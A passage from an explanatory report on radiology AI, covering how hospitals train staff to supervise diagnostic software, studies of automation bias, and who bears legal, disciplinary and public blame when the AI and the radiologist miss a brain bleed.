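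Ramsay and colleagues collected their evidence in 2024, when most trusts hadn't yet started using the software on patients. They report how hospitals prepared their staff, but not whether the preparation worked.

### Learning by trial and error in Brisbane

A large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, did much less to prepare its staff when it introduced software that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 43 interviews with radiologists, registrars (doctors training to be radiologists) and radiographers, held in the year before the launch, during the eight-week introduction and in the year after it.

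Four radiologists tried the software in 2021 and reported good experiences. When the whole department later got it, many people found it cluttered and inaccurate, and one consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel. Four people can check that a product runs, but their approval is weak evidence of how a whole department will respond to it.

Staff received no structured introduction to the software. The company gave one demonstration partway through the rollout, but not everyone attended, and some found it remote from their daily work. One registrar said, "I've just figured it out", and another wasn't sure what the pictures with circles were for. A radiographer said the department had not told most radiographers about the software.

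On their own, some of the doctors adopted the same rule that English hospitals were teaching. One consultant usually wrote the report before looking at the AI's results, and another searched for lung nodules first and then compared. Others ignored the software. One doctor waited hours before signing reports in case AI results were still to come. These responses are understandable, but when each doctor chooses their own method, a hospital can't know whether anyone has checked a particular AI result.

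These studies don't show that England's approach worked better. The English study mostly covers the period before launch, while the Australian one continues for a year afterwards, which gave people more time to become disappointed. The hospitals also used different products, and training could not have stopped the Brisbane software from raising false alarms.

The Brisbane interviews show why a single session isn't enough. Registrars rotate through the department, so many of the people using the software at any time would have arrived after the demonstration. Naicker and colleagues suggest short modules for newcomers, regular refreshers, shared teaching material and local champions. One consultant wanted a monthly session on AI cases, which seems better than another demonstration because the department could choose cases from its own patients in which the software had failed.

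### Four hours or several years

How long people train depends on what they have to judge. In the trial that led the FDA to authorise LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye-screening software, operators who had never photographed eyes before received a single four-hour training session. They learned to take the pictures, improve poor ones and submit them to the software, which produced a result for about 96% of patients.

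A British reporting radiographer starts with a degree in radiography, which usually takes three years. The typical next step is a postgraduate certificate worth 60 credits, or about 600 hours of study, often spread over a year alongside a job. Students write reports on many practice images under a mentor and qualify for a particular area, such as X-rays of the chest or of bones.

| Person | What they must judge | Training |
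|---|---|---|
| Operator in the LumineticsCore trial | Whether a photograph is good enough | One session of four hours |
| American doctor moving to a new type of mammogram | Images made with the new technology | Eight hours, on top of existing qualifications |
| British reporting radiographer | X-rays of a particular kind | Radiography degree, then typically about 600 hours of postgraduate study |
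| British radiologist | Many kinds of scan | Medical school, two years as a junior doctor, then five years of specialist training |

Four hours of training was enough for the operators because they only had to recognise a bad photograph, not find disease, and the software helped by rejecting images it couldn't use. The operators had no way of noticing if the software missed a case of retinopathy, so someone else has to monitor its accuracy.

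A reporting radiographer who checks an AI must be able to find a cancer that the AI missed, which takes the same knowledge as reading the X-ray without AI. The Danish knee clinic had problems because it treated its radiographers as operators.

Even the longest training in the table is mainly about reading images. Someone who has spent years learning what lung cancer looks like still won't necessarily know that a certain product does badly on patients who have had surgery.

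### Who pays, and who has to attend?

Britain expects its future radiologists to understand AI but does little to make sure that they do. Since 2021, the national curriculum for radiology trainees has required them to be able to appraise AI critically, including the limits that come from the data behind it. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025) points out that no examination tests this ability and that there is no structured, mandatory teaching. The Royal College of Radiologists offers a course on AI, but trainees pay for it themselves.

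In a survey that Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues cite, 98.7% of British radiology trainees thought their training should cover AI. But trainees already have a lot of clinical material to learn, and many of the consultants who would teach them are still learning about AI too.

Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, most of whom are trainees, want the specialist examinations to include AI. Candidates could report X-rays alongside an AI's results, some of which would be wrong, and would have to show that they know when to override the software. This would probably do more than another optional course, since trainees study what the examiners ask. It would also test a skill that supervisors need, unlike the proposal to have first-year trainees match AI terms to definitions, which Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues also make.

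They also suggest that AI could act as a second reader for trainees on call, who might then start working nights earlier in their careers. This is risky because it would leave the least experienced doctors to supervise the software when they have the fewest colleagues to ask, and in Dratsch's experiment inexperienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead. The same article cites a British study in which stroke software made errors on 9% of scans. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues make a better suggestion elsewhere, that trainees should show they can recognise emergencies without AI before they go on call.

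Whether qualified staff attend training depends mostly on their employer. The English programme required training before anyone used the AI, but some people had no time to attend, and super users had to fit teaching around their clinical work. In Brisbane, people could use the software even if they had missed the only demonstration. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to support their staff's AI literacy but sets no minimum number of hours.

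The law is more specific for mammography in the United States. Federal rules require doctors to have eight hours of training in a new type of mammography, such as three-dimensional scans, before they read its images independently. The requirement covers new ways of making images but not new software for reading them, so a radiologist may need no training to use an AI that marks cancers on the images.

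### What different roles need to know

Early courses on AI in radiology rarely prepared people to supervise it. *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, a 2021 review, found that most courses taught the basics passively, without practice on real tools. Two years later, *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation* described European training as mostly sporadic professional development outside formal degrees.

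In October 2025, four American societies published *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus that divides the subject by role. Two of the societies represent radiology in general, one represents medical physicists, and one represents specialists in imaging software. According to RSNA (2025), the syllabus appeared in three journals at once.

| Role | What the syllabus expects |
|---|---|
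| User | Know what the product is approved for and which patients it suits, recognise its typical failures, guard against automation bias and report sudden changes in performance |
| Purchaser | Judge the evidence and the costs, test the product on local scans, monitor it after installation and arrange training for users |
| Clinical collaborator | Help developers choose a useful task, label images and decide how to measure success |
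| Developer | Understand clinical work, hospital data, privacy and regulation as well as the algorithm |

With the material divided this way, a radiologist who only uses the software doesn't have to learn how to build it. The division also shows that users have some responsibility for the whole system, since they are often the first to notice that it has changed.

However, the syllabus has no separate supervisor role. It leaves most of the monitoring to the purchaser, who may have a conflict of interest, so a hospital that follows the syllabus would be better off giving the monitoring to someone else.

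It is also deliberately a list of abilities, not a course, so each institution decides how to teach them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports wide agreement that radiologists should learn when to rely on AI and how to oversee it. The review adds that programmes still differ widely in what they teach.

### Does training help people catch errors?

A course can make people more confident without making them better at noticing the AI's mistakes. Surveys such as Walsh and colleagues' study of British radiographers measure how prepared people feel, and the English and Australian interviews also rely on staff's self-reports. These studies can show that people want more training, but not that those who had it supervise the software any better.

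Research on education has started to move beyond studying attitudes. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* found that more than half of the publications it reviewed focused on developing skills. But this category is broad and includes using AI as a tutor to learn ordinary image reading.

Experiments outside medicine have tested the effect of training on errors more directly. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people work alone or in pairs on a simulated flight with an automated aid. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing what the aid missed). If radiologists respond the same way, a lecture on automation bias might stop them from recalling some healthy women whom the AI has flagged, but not from missing cancers that the AI also missed, which Taib's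 experiment suggests are the bigger danger.

Letting people experience a failure may work better than telling them about it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some saw the software fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who saw it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. This was a small laboratory study, but it supports the idea of teaching with real errors from the hospital's own scans.

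In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave written cases and chatbot advice to doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice included deliberate errors scored 73.3%. The course clearly didn't make them immune to bad advice, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

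A proper test of a training course has to count both the AI errors that clinicians miss and the correct results they wrongly reject. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 test cases, and the AI is wrong about 20 of them. Before the course, the radiologist catches eight of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects four of the 80 correct results, which makes 16 wrong readings. After the course, the radiologist catches 12 of the errors but also rejects 12 correct results, which makes 20. The radiologist now catches 50% more errors but is less accurate overall. Accuracy would fall further in ordinary work, where the AI is wrong less often and there are more correct results to reject.

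The trial would also need a group that takes both tests but not the course, because people often improve with practice. Hospitals could run the trial with little extra effort when they introduce a new product. Most departments can't train everyone in the same week, so they could draw lots to decide who goes first and test everyone before the second group starts the course.

### Using a device and supervising a system

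A radiologist who reads scans well with AI may still not know how to supervise it. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare, about half of them regulators. One interviewee distinguished between "how to use a device versus how to supervise a system". A radiologist using the software has to open its result and interpret it for one patient. A supervisor also has to understand how the software reaches its limits, what might change its behaviour and what to do when it fails.

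When a hospital changes the threshold at which its software marks an image, someone has to tell everyone who reads the scans. The software calculates a score for how likely an abnormality is, and people decide how high that score must be for the image to be marked. An X-ray with a score of 45 is marked if the threshold is 40, but not if it is 50. Ramsay and colleagues expect hospitals to adjust thresholds in the first months to control the demand for follow-up scans, so a radiologist who learned in September what an unmarked image means could be wrong by December.

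A supervisor also needs to know which abnormalities the software isn't designed to detect. As one regulator told Macrae, a system may recognise 100 abnormalities without recognising "normal". An image with no marks may therefore show a disease that isn't on the list. Supervisors also can't rely on the software to flag uncertain results for review because, as a developer explained, neural networks can produce wrong results with high confidence. A rule that people should review only low-confidence results would miss those errors.

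Some clinics reorganise their work around an AI product so that patients get results within seconds. These clinics can't quickly replace the product if it fails or the company closes, so staff should practise working without it.

Macrae uses the term "supervisory support" for everything an organisation does to help, monitor and check the people who supervise a system. It includes teaching clinicians to read an AI's output as carefully as they read an X-ray and giving them a way to override the AI. It may also include new jobs. One clinician acted as a liaison between the clinical and technical staff, and another interviewee proposed an "AI nurse" to supervise such systems.

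The interviews from 2019 to 2021 record experts' fears and hopes but don't show which kinds of support work. They do help clarify what the English super-user sessions covered. Most of the content was about using a device: where to find the marks, what the confidence bar means and in which order to read. The main exception was recording agreement with the AI, which helps to supervise the system only if someone has time to study the records.

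iKang could get more from its own checks in the same way. Its sampled re-readings are there to catch radiologists' errors. If the company also noted whether the AI had marked each finding that the radiologist missed, the same sample would show whether the radiologist had dismissed a correct mark or had never received one. The first would be a reason to retrain the radiologist, and the second a reason to look at the software.

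## Who is held responsible when the AI and its supervisor are wrong?

A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Blood clots cause most strokes, and the drug t-PA can dissolve them. But t-PA can do severe harm if the patient is bleeding into the brain, so the doctor first orders a head CT. The AI finds no bleed, the radiologist agrees and signs the report, and the patient gets t-PA. In fact there was a bleed, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

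Legal liability concerns whether anyone owes the patient compensation, which a court may have to decide. In professional discipline, a regulator such as Britain's General Medical Council or an American state medical board decides whether the radiologist is fit to keep practising. Public blame comes from relatives, colleagues and newspapers, and follows no procedure. The radiologist can fare well in one of these and badly in another.

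### When the AI misses the bleed

To win in court, the patient must show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. American and German law share this framework, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In the United States a jury usually decides after hearing experts for each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert. The argument will mostly be about whether the radiologist breached the duty. A wrong report doesn't prove a breach, because the test is whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have found the bleed.

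In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, 176 of 3,902 head CTs had a confirmed bleed. The AI products flagged 24 bleeds (14% of the total) that the first radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist missed eight of those too. When the AI also misses a bleed, its all-clear is no defence in itself, since the radiologist's job was to read the scan, but it may help the radiologist argue that the bleed was hard to see.

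Suing the manufacturer is harder. If a product detects 95% of bleeds, it misses one in 20 even when it works as advertised, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the software's opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. American courts often accept that a manufacturer has met its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor.

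The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets patients claim compensation for defective software without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the patient shows that it is likely. A radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

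A regulator is more concerned with future patients. One missed bleed would rarely end the career of a radiologist with a good record, but a habit of signing reports without looking at the scans might. AI Standard of Care, a website about AI and liability, reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested in April 2024 that American boards hold clinicians, not AI makers, liable for the technology's errors. Boards don't award compensation, so "liable" here means subject to discipline. They have little choice about whom to discipline, because they license doctors and have no power over software companies.

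Regulators can disagree with courts, and with their own tribunals, about how much a failing system should reduce a clinician's blame. In 2011 a six-year-old boy died of sepsis at a hospital in Leicester, where staff were short and a computer failure had delayed his blood results. A jury convicted the trainee doctor treating him, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, of manslaughter. A tribunal that took the hospital's failings into account suspended her for a year. The General Medical Council persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register instead, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. Many doctors believed she had taken the blame for her hospital's failings. The case did not involve AI, but a radiologist who signs a report containing an AI's mistake could end up in a similar position.

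### When the AI is right

Now suppose the AI flags the bleed, but the radiologist looks at the spot, takes it for a harmless calcium deposit and signs the same report. The patient suffers the same injury. The legal test is also the same, but the patient's lawyer can now show that the software flagged a bleed the radiologist missed. A regulator should treat disagreement with the software as part of the job, provided the radiologist looked. In the much simpler public version of the story, the computer found the bleed and the doctor ignored it.

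This is unfair to radiologists if nobody mentions how often such alarms are false. In the comparison of the three AI products, at least one radiologist or product suspected a bleed on 385 scans, and 209 of those scans had none.

### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how potential jurors would see the two versions. In their experiment, which appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. They heard one of five versions, with or without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the bleed:

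| What participants heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants heard how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist got little protection when the AI made the same mistake, because the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. But the radiologist was considerably worse off after overruling an AI that was right, which Bernstein calls the "AI penalty".

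Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears are wrong helped the radiologist. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise treat AI as "magic". Another possible reason is that jurors who hear that the software rarely misses a bleed conclude that one it did miss must have been hard to see.

The penalty gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they believe are false, even when overruling them would be better for patients as a group. Suppose a radiologist overrules 100 flags on stroke patients and is right about 98, but the other two patients get t-PA despite a bleed. If both sue, and jurors vote as they did in the experiment, the radiologist can expect to lose 1.5 cases, compared with 1.1 if there had been no AI. Accepting all 100 flags would avoid those lawsuits, but 98 patients would go without t-PA. In trials, for every ten patients with clots treated within three hours, about one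 more recovered with little or no disability. If all 98 had clots and could otherwise have had the drug, roughly ten would miss that recovery.

The experiment didn't include a case in which a radiologist accepts the AI's false alarm and leaves a stroke patient untreated. Jurors might punish that radiologist too, which would weaken the incentive to agree with the AI.

### Reading the scan twice

In a follow-up, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag in the stroke case. Half heard that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. The rest heard that the radiologist had read it first without AI and then with it, finding no bleed either time. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) in the single-reading group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%)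 in the double-reading group.

The 22-point difference has a plausible range of about 11 to 33 points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figures work out to 41%. After a double reading, the share siding with the patient was roughly the same as in the first experiment when nobody mentioned AI.

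In the double-reading version, the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result and also looked more often. The experiment in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* can't show which of these impressed people. It also didn't include cases in which the AI misses the bleed.

Double reading did not help the patient in the experiment, though hospitals may be tempted to adopt it for legal reasons. The experiments by Pesapane and by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reading a scan before seeing the AI's advice does little to prevent errors when that advice is bad, and can make readers less willing to accept it when it is good. A hospital that requires double reading could therefore win more lawsuits while missing at least as many bleeds as before.

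Participants in both online experiments read a short description and voted alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. The percentages help show which facts make a radiologist seem at fault, but they do not reliably predict how often radiologists will lose.

### Doctors judge much as jurors do

Doctors who agree with the AI still have an advantage when experts judge their decisions. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians to rate a doctor's decision from 1 to 7. Higher scores meant that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one for a cancer patient, the doctor had given one of the two, and the patient had got worse.

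| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Other dose, AI agreed | Other dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | About 6.1 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that following the AI helps the doctor if it recommends standard care and makes no meaningful difference otherwise. But they compare a doctor who accepted the advice with one who rejected it, and these two gave different doses. When the dose is held constant, the AI's support raised the American public's ratings by 0.42 points, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose about 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The differences for German physicians with the standard dose and for the German public with the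 nonstandard dose could be due to chance.

Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly found all these decisions reasonable. Choosing a dose also differs from finding a bleed, which is either there or not. Still, the results suggest that radiologists would feel pressure to agree with the AI even if medical experts replaced jurors.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone because the operator shields the technology from blame, as the crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

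Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The plant's managers, who had known for weeks about a fault that contributed to the accident, got less attention.

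In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. At the steepest angle, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, then started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus had already begun to replace those sensors on other planes, but most American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

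Elish notes that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. That leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can fail. Software that assists a radiologist is in much the same position, because its approved use assumes that a qualified person reads every scan. If the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the manufacturer can answer that the radiologist should have caught it.

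In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame rather than the technicians. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of investigation had traced the overdoses to its software by the time the press reported them. A missed bleed is different because the scan stays in the archive, and the bleed may seem obvious once people know where to look.

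Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but the two can overlap. She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Does a mandated check create one?

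Requiring a radiologist to review every AI result doesn't automatically create a moral crumple zone. The radiologist in the stroke case was better placed to catch the error than the operators at Three Mile Island were, because the evidence was on the screen. If the bleed was plain and the radiologist had time to find it, it is fair to blame the radiologist.

Holding the radiologist responsible stops being fair when they couldn't realistically have done what the rule demands. A radiologist needs to know where the product tends to fail, which threshold the hospital has set and whether the software ran at all. The average iKang radiologist reads 200 images a day and may not have time for this. The Danish radiographers who had to act on the AI's knee results had neither the training nor the authority to overrule it.

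A hospital could check whether a radiologist is fairly blamed for missing a bleed by asking ten others to read the same scan. They would need to see the AI's original result, have the same amount of time, and receive the scan among ordinary ones so that they don't know which is in dispute. If nine of them find the bleed, the first radiologist should have to explain the miss. If seven miss it, another radiologist in the same position would probably have made the same mistake, and the hospital should look at the software and the workload instead.

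Sometimes nobody is at fault. If the software misses 10% of bleeds, a careful radiologist misses 14%, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss about 1.4%. That is two or three of the 176 bleeds in the comparison, and probably more in practice, because faint bleeds are hard for both to detect. Sweden and Denmark compensate many injured patients through a public insurance scheme without requiring proof of negligence.

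### Who controls what

The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have changed.

| Who | What they control | When they should answer for a missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Training data, design, instructions and updates | The product does worse than claimed, or the company knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it |
| Hospital | Choice of product, local testing, workload and protocol | It skipped the tests or left too little time to read the scans |
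| Monitoring team | Error records, and advice to restrict or suspend the product | It saw misses increasing and did nothing |
| Radiologist | The reading and the signed report | A competent colleague would have found the bleed in the same conditions |

Suppose an update in March made the software worse at finding small bleeds, the monitoring team noticed in April, and our patient arrived in May. The radiologist read the scan as before, but most of the responsibility now lies with the monitoring team. If the team had asked for the product to be suspended and managers had refused, it lies with the managers. Nobody can work this out afterwards unless the hospital has recorded the software version, the AI's result, how long the radiologist spent on the scan and the warnings staff sent.

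Doctors disagree about how to share responsibility. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. For *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, Negash, Gundlack and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 39 German physicians, only two of whom worked in radiology or radiotherapy. The physicians wanted the law to clarify responsibilities before AI came into use. One family doctor said the developer should be responsible for the technical side and keep checking it.

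### When people blame the hospital

The supervising clinician doesn't always take all the blame. In two studies in npj Digital Public Health, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at how people react to hospitals after a patient is harmed. According to the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file a complaint and consider legal action if AI had been involved than if only a human physician had. The reaction was milder when people saw the physician as working actively with the AI rather than just relying on it.

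This fits Bernstein's follow-up, in which people were more forgiving of a radiologist who had formed an independent opinion. But their judgment depended on how they saw the physician's involvement. A hospital could improve that perception by making its doctors more visible, whether or not they have enough time to catch an error. If a doctor's involvement reassures the public, the hospital gets fewer complaints, but the doctor may still be held responsible for the mistake.

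### What insurers will cover

Insurers increasingly require a human check, even where the law doesn't. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* quotes contract wording that limits cover to readings a licensed physician has reviewed and authenticated: "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". A hospital with such a policy would have to pay for the autonomous software's mistakes itself. Insurers are wary because one faulty program can harm many more patients at once than one careless radiologist can.

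The policy requires a review but sets no standard for it. A radiologist who glances at the AI's result and signs may comply as fully as one who studies the scan.

Insurers differ in how they cover AI, though. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no exclusion for AI and would still defend a physician if AI played a part in a claim. She said some other insurers were introducing special cover for practices that rely heavily on AI. Works in Progress also mentions an "Absolute AI Exclusion" from the insurer Berkley, but Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors and professional services, not specifically for malpractice.

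Hospitals may find a gap between their insurance policies. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) warns that insurers are adding broad AI exclusions to cyber, professional and general liability policies. Some exclude claims arising from "algorithmic processes", which could include software that only sorts the radiologist's queue. If the malpractice policy covers the radiologist's reading but another policy excludes the hospital's choice of software, the hospital has a financial reason to describe the case as the radiologist's mistake.

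Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening software LumineticsCore, reimburses clinics for damages that result from a wrong classification if they use the software exactly as the FDA label prescribes. A clinic loses that protection if it screens someone the label excludes, such as a patient who already has a retinopathy diagnosis.

### The technician who volunteers

Suppose a radiographer on night shifts starts checking head CTs that the AI has cleared, though it isn't in her job description and nobody has asked her to. Twice she spots a bleed and phones the radiologist. On a third scan she sees nothing, the radiologist signs the report, and the patient turns out to have a bleed.

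No court seems to have decided such a case, but general legal principles give some idea of the outcome. The patient would normally sue the hospital, because employers are liable for negligence by staff in the course of their work. A task can count as part of that work even if it isn't in the job description, especially if the clinician's manager knew about it and let it continue. If the manager had told her to stop, she would have a weaker case that it was part of her work.

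A British case about another brain bleed shows how this can protect the employee. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he might wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home, and the bleeding left him with permanent disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held the trust responsible for the misleading information, which it judged by what a competent, well-informed receptionist would have said rather than by a doctor's standard.

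A radiographer who looks for bleeds may face a stricter test, because she has taken on a specialist task. The law usually doesn't oblige people to help, but someone who starts to help must take reasonable care. Her colleagues may also have come to rely on her. If the radiologist has started reading faster because she usually phones about a bleed, the radiologist is treating the lack of a call as a sign that there is no bleed, which nobody authorised.

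Professional discipline is a greater personal risk for the radiographer. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates British radiographers, requires them to work only where they have the knowledge, skills and experience. A radiographer can defend phoning a radiologist about something that worries her much more easily than she could defend telling a doctor that the scan is clear.

The hospital should put her role in writing or ask her to stop. A written role would specify which scans she checks, whom she calls, and that no one should draw conclusions from her silence. The hospital would also train her and confirm that its insurance covers the work. Such roles may become more common. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* (2026) tested how well five technologists detected bleeds on 100 head CTs, with and without AI.

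### One name on the report

There is a good case for naming one person who is responsible for each reading. The family doctor then knows whom to phone, and the patient has someone who can explain a mistake. Naming one person also keeps two overseers from each leaving the job to the other.

Being accountable can also make people more careful. For *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a similar flight simulation with students. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Students who had to justify something else, such as how fast they responded, didn't improve in the same way.

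The evidence from radiology is less encouraging. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for accuracy had no significant effect, and some NHS radiographers who knew they would be held responsible for a missed cancer accepted AI flags they suspected were false. Penalties for bad outcomes seem to encourage such caution. Hospitals would probably do better to judge staff on how they reached a decision, for example whether they looked at the marked area and recorded why they disagreed with the AI.

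The argument against naming only the radiologist is that everyone else can then avoid responsibility. The manufacturer can sell its product as an aid, the insurer can require a doctor's signature for cover, and the hospital can point to the doctor who reviewed the scan. None of them then has to pay for more reading time or better software. This is a strong objection to holding the radiologist responsible for everything, but not to naming the person who read the scan. The hospital could also name whoever chose the product, set the threshold and decided how many scans each radiologist reads in a shift.

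A company that advertises its software as more accurate than most radiologists could also agree by contract to pay part of the damages when a radiologist follows the software's incorrect advice. Digital Diagnostics already accepts more liability than that for software that works without a clinician. Other companies have little reason to offer such terms as long as hospitals buy their products without asking for them.
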